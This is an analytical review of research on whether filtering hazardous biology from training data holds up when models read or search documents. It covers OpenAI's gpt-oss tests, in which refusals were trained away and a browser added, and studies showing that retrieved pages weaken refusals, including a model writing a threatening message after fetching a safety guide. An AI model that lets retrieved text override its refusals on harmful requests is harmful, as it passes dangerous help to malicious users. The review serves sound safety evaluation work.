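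The ICLR chart shows the unfiltered model, the filtered models, and the filtered models with circuit breaking. It doesn't show an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, so readers can't tell from it whether filtering adds any protection when the model has a passage to read. Filtering probably adds little, because on its own it barely changed the open-book scores. It mainly makes the combination more durable. If fine-tuning destroys the circuit breaking, a filtered model still lacks the stored knowledge, though it can again use a passage to answer questions on the subject.

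Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against some other attacks. Without a document in the context, filtering held up better than circuit breaking against one kind of hostile prompt and worse against another. The combined models did well against both, and they also better withstood attacks that interfere directly with a model's internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend using several safeguards together. This seems sensible for a hosted model, since users can't remove the circuit breaking.

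### What the test leaves out

Every model received the right abstract, so the experiment didn't test whether a filtered model could find it. O'Brien and colleagues liken the open-book condition to "RAG with perfect retrieval", with no misleading or conflicting text around the answer. The experiments on search queries and unfamiliar names suggest that a filtered model would do somewhat worse if it had to search for itself. The open-book score is therefore probably close to the highest these models could reach on these questions. It doesn't set a limit for harder tasks, where a search agent might gather and combine many documents.

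The questions were also designed to be easy. If a non-expert finds a question trivial with the abstract to hand, a model may only need to match a phrase in the abstract to one of the choices, without understanding the biology. Questions that required combining facts from two abstracts, or calculating from reported measurements, would have shown whether filtered models fall further behind as the reading becomes more demanding. I expect they would, because background knowledge matters more when the abstract doesn't state the answer, but the experiment gives no evidence either way.

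The models also trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, which leaves room for a question and an abstract but not a full research paper. A search agent's record of queries, pages and reasoning would soon exceed that length.

EleutherAI warns that the models don't follow instructions and often fall into repetition because they weren't trained as assistants, so structured tests suit them best. The open-book scores therefore don't show whether a finished assistant could turn several papers into a usable plan. The low scores on *CL-bench* suggest that this is much harder than picking out a fact.

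Increasing model size could narrow or widen the open-book gap between filtered and unfiltered models. A larger filtered model would be better at extracting information from the passage, which should bring its score closer to that of an unfiltered model. But a larger unfiltered model would also have more background knowledge to combine with the passage. For simple lookups, better reading probably matters more, so the gap should shrink as models grow. On tasks that need much unstated background, the gap could persist or widen.

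The abstracts came from the same collection of papers that supplied the filter's keyword list and many of its classifier's training examples, so the filter was unusually well matched to the questions. The open-book result is more convincing because even this filter couldn't stop the models from using the abstracts. The closed-book result may be less general, since a developer filtering for real hazards might not have such a good sample of what to remove.

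### Other filtering experiments

Two other prominent filtering studies measured what models had learned but not what they could do with a document.

| Study | Models | Subject removed | Closed-book effect | Open-book test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | Near chance with choices hidden | Yes, with the abstract supplied |
| Chen and colleagues | Size undisclosed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A third of the margin over chance lost | No |
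| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | Near chance on two medical exams | None among the main experiments |

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Their unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance on the WMDP questions, so it had little knowledge to lose and the experiment provided little evidence about more capable models. The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. Chen and colleagues left to future work the question of how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or information in the prompt could restore.

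Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They express it as a compute slowdown, based on how well a model predicts medical text. If a filtered model trained with computation $C$ reaches a prediction error, or loss, of $L$ on that text, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)},$$

where $C_0(L)$ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For their largest model, it was more than 7,000 with token removal, which replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, and about 30 with document filtering. Both figures increased with model size.

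The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it sounds, because it appears to rely on extending the trend to models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained. They increased the amount of training text along with model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation would have about 21 million parameters, while their smallest model had 61 million. The figure of 30 for document filtering corresponds to a model size well within their range.

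The slowdown in predicting text also doesn't directly measure how much knowledge a model has lost. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance, even though their slowdowns differed enormously. On open-ended questions, however, models trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect.

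Document filtering was also less durable in Rathi and Radford's study than in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a model up to the unfiltered model's level. For the largest models, the attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to undo document filtering as to undo the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, and 13 times as much to undo token removal. *Deep Ignorance* found document filtering more than ten times as durable as earlier safeguards. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer shouldn't assume that the larger advantage holds everywhere.

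Token removal might also affect how well a model reads retrieved text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still saw plenty of general biology and some specialist words, whereas a model trained with token removal rarely sees the field's vocabulary. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models could repeat medical words from a prompt but almost always misused them, so such a model might struggle with a medical abstract.

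Cohen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their models read passages well after training on text with names replaced. But those models, like the ones tested in *SynthWorlds*, had to cope only with missing names. A passage about an enzyme may make little sense to a model that doesn't know what enzymes do. An open-book test of token-filtered models would help settle this. It would need only the kind of medical questions that Rathi and Radford already used, with source passages added.

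Simple probes of the same models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes of the unfiltered model, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on harmless ones. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A token-filtered assistant might therefore recognise that a retrieved page belongs to the removed field but be unable to judge which pages in that field are dangerous.

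### Attempts to go further

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the open-book test with a larger filtered model, or with a filtered model that had to run its own searches. One obstacle is cost, because a fair comparison requires training two models from scratch. Another may be a lack of interest. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien remarks that he has seen little about data filtering from developers of open-source models.

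The closest later design was used on ordinary search-augmented models. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the length of a model's reasoning before a search affects its use of the results. For most question sets, the researchers sampled eight answers from each model without search and kept only the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In the analysis of reasoning length, the model wrote its own query, but the researchers inserted the correct documents into the results so that poor retrieval wouldn't affect the comparison.

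This procedure could be adapted for filtered models, and it would add a step that O'Brien and colleagues left out, since the model has to decide what to ask. It still wouldn't show whether the model's query could find the right documents, because the model is given them whatever it asks. A model can also fail a question without lacking knowledge of the whole field. If it can't name a particular protein, it may still know thousands of related facts that help it understand the document.

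A better experiment would compare a filtered and an unfiltered model under four conditions: no documents, the correct passage, a fixed document collection that each model searches, and the open web. The drop from the supplied passage to the fixed collection would measure how much filtering impairs searching. Comparing the two models with the passage supplied would measure how much filtering impairs reading. The public 6.9-billion-parameter models make a small version affordable, but someone would first have to train them to follow instructions and use a search tool.

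## Browsing tests of full-scale models

OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of a large filtered model with a live web browser. It tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, OpenAI removed hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, from the training data by reusing the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

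The researchers wanted to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars could do with the released weights. They trained the model to stop refusing, gave it a browser and trained it further on biology. They kept this version private and compared it with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are also private, and with other companies' open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1.

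### Biology scores

Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on four tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things that specialists know but rarely publish, and some answers would normally require tracking down a paper's authors. The long-form test requires detailed written answers about how someone might create a biological threat. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions, each about a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added. TroubleshootingBench has 52 similar questions, based on protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that aren't online.

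The scores below are percentages, rounded from the charts in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. All the gpt-oss columns are for versions without refusals. The expert figures come from the study and from the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's description of the model and its safety tests.

| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss, no browser | gpt-oss, browser | gpt-oss, browser and biology training | o3, browser | R1, no browser |
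|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80 (consensus), 63 (80th percentile) | 67 | 75 | 76 | about 75 | 69 |
| Long-form questions | about 20 | 63 | 67 | 72 | 72 | 74 |
| ProtocolQA | 54, median 42 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 39 | 24 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36 (80th percentile) | 24 | 25 | 26 | 32 | 18 |

The models did well on questions that require written knowledge and badly on finding errors in laboratory work. gpt-oss scored well below the experts on both troubleshooting tests, even after training aimed partly at that weakness.

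Wallace and colleagues credit most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding the browser. The two helped on different tests. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused them all, and removing refusals alone raised the score to 63%. The model seldom refused on the other three tests, so removing refusals there made little difference or slightly lowered the score. On the tacit knowledge test, the browser added about eight points and the biology training less than one.

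The smaller differences could easily be noise. With 108 questions and a score near 25%, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 108} \approx 4$ percentage points, and with 52 questions it is about 6. Asking the same questions in both conditions removes some of that error, but the one-point gain with the browser on TroubleshootingBench is still no evidence that browsing helped.

The fully trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company therefore concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold.

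Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement. It noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, which made ProtocolQA especially important to the decision. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. A written test also can't establish how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory; that takes trials with human participants.

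The comparison with R1 and other open-weight models has a different weakness. Those models had no browser and no additional training on these four tests, so their scores probably underestimate what an attacker could get from them.

### What the browser added

Four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, are more informative about browsing because they include Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that seems to use R1. The table covers three of them and omits the fourth, on virology troubleshooting, because its figures are too uncertain.

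| Test | gpt-oss, no browser | gpt-oss, browser | R1, no browser | R1-based product, browser | o3, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with selected pathogens | 49 | 54 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Common molecular biology methods | 48 | 49 | 43 | 44 | 48 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 42 | 50 | 27 | 43 | 55 |

Browsing helped both models most with rare expert knowledge and hardly at all with common methods, which presumably appeared many times in their training data. The additional biology training made no clear difference to gpt-oss here. Wallace and colleagues found that, on average across the SecureBio tests, their strongest versions of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing.

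The researchers also tried giving gpt-oss more computation instead of more information, by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer. This didn't raise the scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. The browser did raise the tacit knowledge score, which suggests that the model lacked information on those questions and that more reasoning couldn't make up for it.

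Of the three tests, the pathogen test is probably the closest to what OpenAI's filter was meant to remove. Browsing raised the scores of gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1 on this test by about the same amount, roughly six points. If browsing had mainly restored filtered text, gpt-oss should have gained more than a model without such a filter. On rare expert knowledge, R1 gained about twice as much as gpt-oss. If DeepSeek used no comparable filter, these results give no sign that browsing especially helped the filtered model.

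That is weak evidence, however. R1 started from lower scores, so it had more room to improve. Perplexity may have trained its version further, and OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that the browsing setup for R1 introduced some uncertainty.

### The missing unfiltered twin

The gpt-oss study doesn't measure how much filtered knowledge browsing restored, because OpenAI had no otherwise identical model trained without the filter for comparison. A browser also supplies information that even an unfiltered model would lack, such as facts too obscure for any model to have memorised and research published after June 2024, when the training data for gpt-oss ends.

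To isolate the filter's effect, let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be a filtered model's scores without and with search, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ the scores of its unfiltered twin. Filtering costs $U_0 - F_0$ points without search and $U_1 - F_1$ with it. The share of the loss that search restores is

$$R = 1 - \frac{U_1 - F_1}{U_0 - F_0}.$$

The gpt-oss study reports only $F_0$ and $F_1$, about 67 and 75 on tacit knowledge. Those scores are compatible with very different twins, as these invented cases show.

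| Invented twin's score without search | Twin's score with search | What the filter cost without search | What search restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 75 | Nothing | Nothing, since nothing was lost |
| 75 | 75 | 8 points | All of it |
| 79 | 83 | 12 points | A third |

The closest match to gpt-oss was o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general benchmarks. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better on biology. They used the same training to remove its refusals. The two models scored similarly, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that halving the biology data had no substantial effect.

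This result is about halving, which is much milder than filtering because a model that trains on fifty of the hundred documents containing a fact will probably still learn it. It is also unclear from the study whether o4-mini's training text had gone through the filters OpenAI reused for gpt-oss. If it had, the comparison provides no information about what those filters removed.

The models also differ in their general factual knowledge. In the model card, OpenAI reports that without browsing, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 16.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and o4-mini answered 23.4%. Both models could browse on the card's long-form biology questions, which might hide a difference in their stored knowledge.

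In his LessWrong thread, O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, writes that he finds it hard to reconcile OpenAI's negative result with the positive results from his own team and Anthropic. The amount of data removed could explain much of the difference. The *Deep Ignorance* questions were also close to the removed material. OpenAI tested a far larger model on troubleshooting and unpublished know-how, much of which may never have been in the filtered documents.

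Nobody outside OpenAI can choose between these explanations without details of the company's filters. Wallace and colleagues leave open the possibility that the filter mattered. They list further training on the removed documents as an experiment that might have raised the scores more, since many harmful capabilities depend on world knowledge.

### Where search helps

Search is most useful when the answer is already written down and the task requires little else. Short factual questions are the clearest case. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI says that o3 with browsing answered 95.4% of SimpleQA correctly, which is higher than the figure it had published for o3 without browsing.

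In the cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study, by contrast, browsing rarely helped. Wallace and colleagues trained another version of the model on hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string, and gave it a terminal and a browser. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something that helped it make progress in only 4%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts that used it.

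Information from the web couldn't have prevented most of the model's failures. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. In simulated company networks, where the task required a series of steps, no model succeeded without hints.

Browsing and removing refusals produced most of the biology gain, but they could probably do little in these cybersecurity competitions. OpenAI reports filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but doesn't mention cybersecurity, so there was probably little filtered knowledge for the browser to restore. Removing refusals couldn't help because the released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks.

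A more skilled agent might get more from the same browser. A software agent that can test a suggestion immediately can learn from an imperfect web page, and agents in late 2026 are far better at long tasks than gpt-oss was.

Search also adds little when a model already knows the answer. *WildSEEK* (August 2026) reported that turning search on did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on factual and analytical questions. A model whose training data was filtered to remove a subject should gain more from search on that subject than these models did in general, so these results can't replace tests of filtered models.

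### Why evaluators block the answers

Evaluators who give a model a browser have to stop it from looking up the answers to the test. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that somebody had posted the solutions. In the biology tests with browsing, OpenAI removed a list of blocked sites from the search results. A classifier then checked the record of each attempt for signs of cheating, and staff reviewed every attempt it flagged.

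For the hacking competitions, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search several times for sites with published solutions, and they blocked everything it found. They also blocked pages that contained the flag and, with some exceptions, pages that contained the challenge's name. They saw no cheating through the browser. The 4% figure therefore comes from tests without access to the pages most likely to help.

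This is reasonable for a hacking competition, since a real target doesn't come with a published solution. ProtocolQA's questions, however, start from published protocols, which contain the correct step. A scientist whose experiment has failed would usually have the original protocol or could look it up. Blocking the original makes the test a fairer measure of the model's own ability to diagnose a problem, but it also makes search look less useful than it would be to that scientist.

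Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model solves 25 of 100 such questions without search. With search, it solves 28 if the original protocols are blocked and 60 if they aren't. The three-point gain is the relevant measure of how much search helps with a procedure that nobody has published in correct form. The 35-point gain is a closer measure for a published procedure, although some of it might come from pages that discuss the test itself.

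A training filter removes published text, so a browsing test that blocks the pages containing the answers misses much of what search could restore. The open-book result of O'Brien and colleagues is close to the most that retrieval could restore on easy questions, and OpenAI's ProtocolQA result is closer to the least.

The protocols in TroubleshootingBench aren't online, so it doesn't need a block list to hide them, and a browser could help only by finding related advice. The benchmark is therefore a good test of reasoning about laboratory work, but it can't measure how well a model would recover published knowledge.

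Block lists can also make scores from different dates hard to compare. After the outside review, OpenAI reran o3 on ProtocolQA with a block list to match the conditions for gpt-oss. METR adds that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. Anyone comparing ProtocolQA scores across system cards needs to know which version each one used and which web pages the model could open.

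Evaluators could publish three scores for each test: without search, with search but some sites blocked, and with unrestricted search. They would need to check the unrestricted runs for pages that discuss the test itself. AI products can also block sites, but as a safeguard for users, to keep the model from finding hazardous pages.

### Evaluations from 2026

By December 2026, gpt-oss, o3 and R1 are old, and newer models know far more biology. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with biological content filtering turned off. On SecureBio's tests of expert-level knowledge, the model scored higher than every human expert. Its results on agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive.

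Such high scores leave little room to measure the effect of search. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. If a model gets 97% without a browser, the browser can add at most three points. These tests could still be useful for studying a filter. If a filtered model scored 60% and an unfiltered version of the same model scored 97%, the test could show how much of that 37-point gap search closed.

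No 2026 system card or government evaluation appears to report chemical or biological scores both with and without search for a model whose developer says whether it filtered the training text. Most of the published comparisons concern safeguards or differences between models.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* examines another closed OpenAI model with and without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its service. Without them, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information. SecureBio then tested whether the protected version could tell high-risk biology questions from harmless ones. Both tests are relevant to a hosted product, but they don't separate what the model learned in training from what it might have looked up.

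Meta's 2026 *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a wider range of tests, covering formal and tacit knowledge, experimental design, and private tasks that stand in for work on harmful agents. It distinguishes between helping people with low or moderate skill make medium-impact weapons and helping highly skilled people make high-impact ones. Meta doesn't appear to have published a comparison of results with and without web search. Such a comparison would be useful for both groups, since a specialist may know what to search for and a novice may depend on the model to decide.

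Government evaluations of open-weight models are no more informative on this point. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

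GLM-5.2 answered such questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI compared the model's behaviour with and without those jailbreaks but did not report a comparison with and without search. In its discussion of safeguards, CAISI did not mention whether Z.ai filtered the training text. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

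Other official evaluations have focused on different subjects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, focuses on the cybersecurity capabilities of a model that its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release with open weights. In its 2026 evaluation of a DeepSeek model, CAISI tested general science, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores well on general science can probably understand a biology paper, but those scores don't measure what it would find on its own.

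Testing a model with search on and off isn't difficult, and researchers have already done it for other safety questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran two existing benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, with and without search, through a chat website and the programming interface for software developers. Search and the choice of interface together changed the answers in ways that accuracy scores didn't reflect. The study therefore also recorded how consistent the answers were, whether the cited sources supported them and how often the models declined to answer.

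The same records would help explain a filtered model's score. A wrong answer that cites no relevant source suggests that the search failed. If the model cites the right paper and still answers incorrectly, it probably had trouble understanding or using what it found. Evaluators would need to count refusals separately.

Government evaluators could do much of this for open-weight models without the developer's help. CAISI already runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could connect a browser and publish scores with and without it. However, only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to train an unfiltered twin. A cheaper substitute would be to publish scores, with and without search, for smaller filtered and unfiltered models trained in the same way as the released one.

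## Studies of whether retrieval weakens refusals

The studies in this section tested ordinary assistants, not models filtered to remove dangerous knowledge. GPT-4o is a partial exception because OpenAI used biosecurity filters on it, but nobody compared it with an unfiltered version. The results still matter for filtered models because such models can read any missing knowledge that a search tool puts in their context, and whether they pass it on depends on their refusal training. If retrieval also weakens refusals, adding search to a filtered model undermines both the filtering and the refusal training.

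### Harmless pages and harmful answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions covering 16 kinds of misuse, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from about 20 million. Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers judged unsafe rose from 0.3% without the paragraphs to 9.2% with them, and most of the other models also gave markedly more unsafe answers.

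Wikipedia rarely supplied the harmful answers, since only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained one. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe answers, depending on what the search had returned.

| Model | No documents | Paragraphs without a harmful answer | At least one paragraph with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
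| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Retrieving a paragraph with a harmful answer made an unsafe response several times more likely. But such paragraphs were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came when the retrieved paragraphs were all harmless. Removing every harmful paragraph from the collection would have lowered the model's rate of unsafe responses only from 9.2% to about 8%, assuming it then answered the affected questions unsafely as often as the rest.

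An and colleagues read a sample of these answers to see where the harmful content came from. When someone asked how to escape a police chase, Llama-3-8B turned a passage about GPS trackers that police attach to fleeing cars into a tip for the driver. Most of its other tips weren't in the paragraphs it was given, although it was told to use only those. The same model followed that instruction closely on harmless questions. When given five irrelevant paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% of those questions correctly, so it was hardly using its memory.

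Gemma-7B looks safe in the table because it is poor at finding answers in the paragraphs it is given, including harmful ones. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, it got 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, often responding that the paragraphs contained nothing relevant. The other models got 64% to 78% right and refused fewer than 5%.

Retrieval didn't make every attack easier. An and colleagues optimised jailbreak text against Llama-3-8B without documents, and it mostly stopped working when they added documents.

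### Search agents and safety prompts

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, let the model decide whether to search. They built agents from four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One agent could search Wikipedia, and others could search the open web. Some versions also had a safety prompt, an instruction to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards.

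The table gives the percentage of tasks each model refused on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks for web agents. The open-web columns show results for the agent built with the same software as the Wikipedia agent.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Open web | Open web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 68 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 75 | 62 | 79 |
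| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 79 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 70 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 70 | 57 | 73 |

Averaged over the five models, refusals fell from 84% without retrieval to 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with the open web, so nearly all of the drop came from adding a search tool rather than from the wider choice of pages. The safety prompt raised the averages to about 72% and 70%, but its effect varied. On XSTest, a set of 200 simpler unsafe questions, it raised the Llama agent's refusals with Wikipedia from 86% to 97%, close to the plain model's 98%. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 85% to 76%, though the margins of error overlap.

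Yu and colleagues say that search agents often behave less safely than models with their refusals removed, but this is mainly true of their questions about social bias. On SafeArena, all four open-weight agents in the table refused more often than versions of the same models with their refusals removed. The exception was a separate run in which Llama, using a vector search of Wikipedia, refused only 36% of the tasks, compared with 54% for the version with its refusals removed and no search.

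Fewer refusals also don't always mean much more harm. With the open web, Llama's refusals on XSTest fell by ten points, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5. The model often answered without saying anything dangerous. On SafeArena, its safety score fell more, from 4.71 to 4.18.

In a further test on Llama, one retrieved document caused most of the change, and retrieving many more over several rounds added little. (An and colleagues, though, found that unsafe answers increased with the number of paragraphs.) Better search queries didn't make the agent less safe, even though they tripled the share of relevant documents found in a separate retrieval test. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens refusals. But their agents differed from the plain models in instructions and software as well as documents. The study also didn't test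 irrelevant pages, so it couldn't show whether any text would weaken refusals or only text about the harmful subject.

### Pages that warn against the act

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied how retrieved web pages affect models' answers to harmful requests. They took 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and gathered 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 (argues or warns against the act) to 5 (supplies what the request asks for). Eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests, usually after fetching a page that the user had specified. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

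| What the model received | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |
| Page that warns against the act | 2.25 |
| Page that supplies what the request asks for | 2.91 |
| Relevant page, average of all five ratings | 2.66 |
| Same relevant pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Same relevant pages, fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |

Relevant pages raised the share of answers scoring 3 or more from 28.7% to 47.1%. Off-topic pages did not raise it, even though the models fetched them in the same way. This is strong evidence against the idea that retrieved text weakens refusals whatever its topic.

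Most surprisingly, the warning pages increased harmful compliance. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a threatening message, but wrote one after fetching a fire warden's guide to handling such threats. The guide contained only safety procedures. Nawal and colleagues describe the average effect as a 25% increase in harmful compliance. This means that the mean score rose from 1.80 to 2.25, on a scale that starts at 1, not that 25% more answers were harmful. The average score rose for seven of the eight models, but the effect was statistically reliable for only five.

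The warning effect was much smaller in some closed models. It was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. On chemical and biological requests alone, warning pages had no effect on o4-mini or Claude and slightly lowered GPT-4's score. DeepSeek-V3 and the Gemini models still gave more harmful answers, by 0.31 to 0.48 points.

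### Fetching the page before the request

In the test reported in the last row of the table, the model first fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request only afterwards. This lowered the average score from 2.66 to 2.44. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has already acted on it by fetching a page.

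One experiment tested whether the extra turn in the conversation could explain the improvement by itself. Across six models given the most helpful pages, separate fetching lowered the score by 0.29 points, while a harmless exchange followed by the usual combined request lowered it by only 0.10. Separate fetching also improved ordinary performance, raising the average accuracy of seven models on trivia questions from 69% to 85%.

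Even so, about three-quarters of the increase over the no-page score remained. A search agent also can't use the design as is, because it has to know the request to decide what to fetch. A developer could use one copy of a model to search and pass the text to a fresh copy that answers. This setup would resemble pasting the page into the prompt, which scored about the same as separate fetching.

Five of six closed models gave less harmful answers when they fetched the page first, but DeepSeek-V3's harmfulness score rose by 0.37. Among the Qwen models, the reduction in harm shrank from 0.41 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion.

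### Pages that contain the answer

A filtered model would be most useful to a malicious user when it retrieves a page containing exactly what the filter removed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested a similar case with ordinary models. They had Claude write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help answer, and used a balanced set of 346. They asked five open-weight models each question without documents, with the article that held the answer, with related articles that didn't, and with random articles on harmless subjects.

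The table shows how often the answers were correct. Its last column gives the models' scores on harmless questions from another benchmark, also with the answer supplied.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles | Harmless questions, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
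| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.4% |

Given the right article, the models answered 41% to 91% of harmful questions correctly, up from 6% to 26%. This increase alone doesn't show that retrieval weakened refusals, because a model that was always willing to answer would also have improved once it had the facts. These models know few such details. Without documents, they answered only 4% to 10% of the harmless questions correctly.

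The last column better shows how well refusals worked. When given the answer, Llama and Phi got about 90% of the harmless questions right but only 41% of the harmful ones, and refusals probably account for most of the difference. Qwen and Ministral did at least as well on the harmful questions as on the harmless ones, so their refusals seem to have given almost no protection. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in difficulty and Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave credit for partial answers to the harmful questions.

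The low scores with random articles come largely from the instructions, which makes them less reassuring than they look. The models were told to answer from their own knowledge when they had no documents, but in every other condition they were told to use only the documents provided. A model that received articles about gardening and followed these instructions would have nothing to say about weapons, even if it was willing to help.

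Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore separated refusals on safety grounds from replies that the documents lacked the answer. Replies about missing information became more common with related articles and more common still with random ones. If a filtered model withholds dangerous knowledge only because its documents lack it, the public is protected only until a search finds it, whereas a model that refuses on safety grounds might keep refusing after it has found the answer.

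### Harm from the page and harm from memory

Studies seem to conflict on whether harmless pages about a dangerous subject lead to more harmful answers. An et al. and Nawal et al. found that they do. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, related articles clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen. The rate rose slightly for Phi, and for Gemma, Llama and Ministral it was about the same as without documents, or lower.

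The two 2026 studies disagree much less about the three models they both tested, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, warning pages raised Qwen's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but did not reliably change Gemma's or Llama's. Their average was higher partly because four of their eight models were versions of Qwen.

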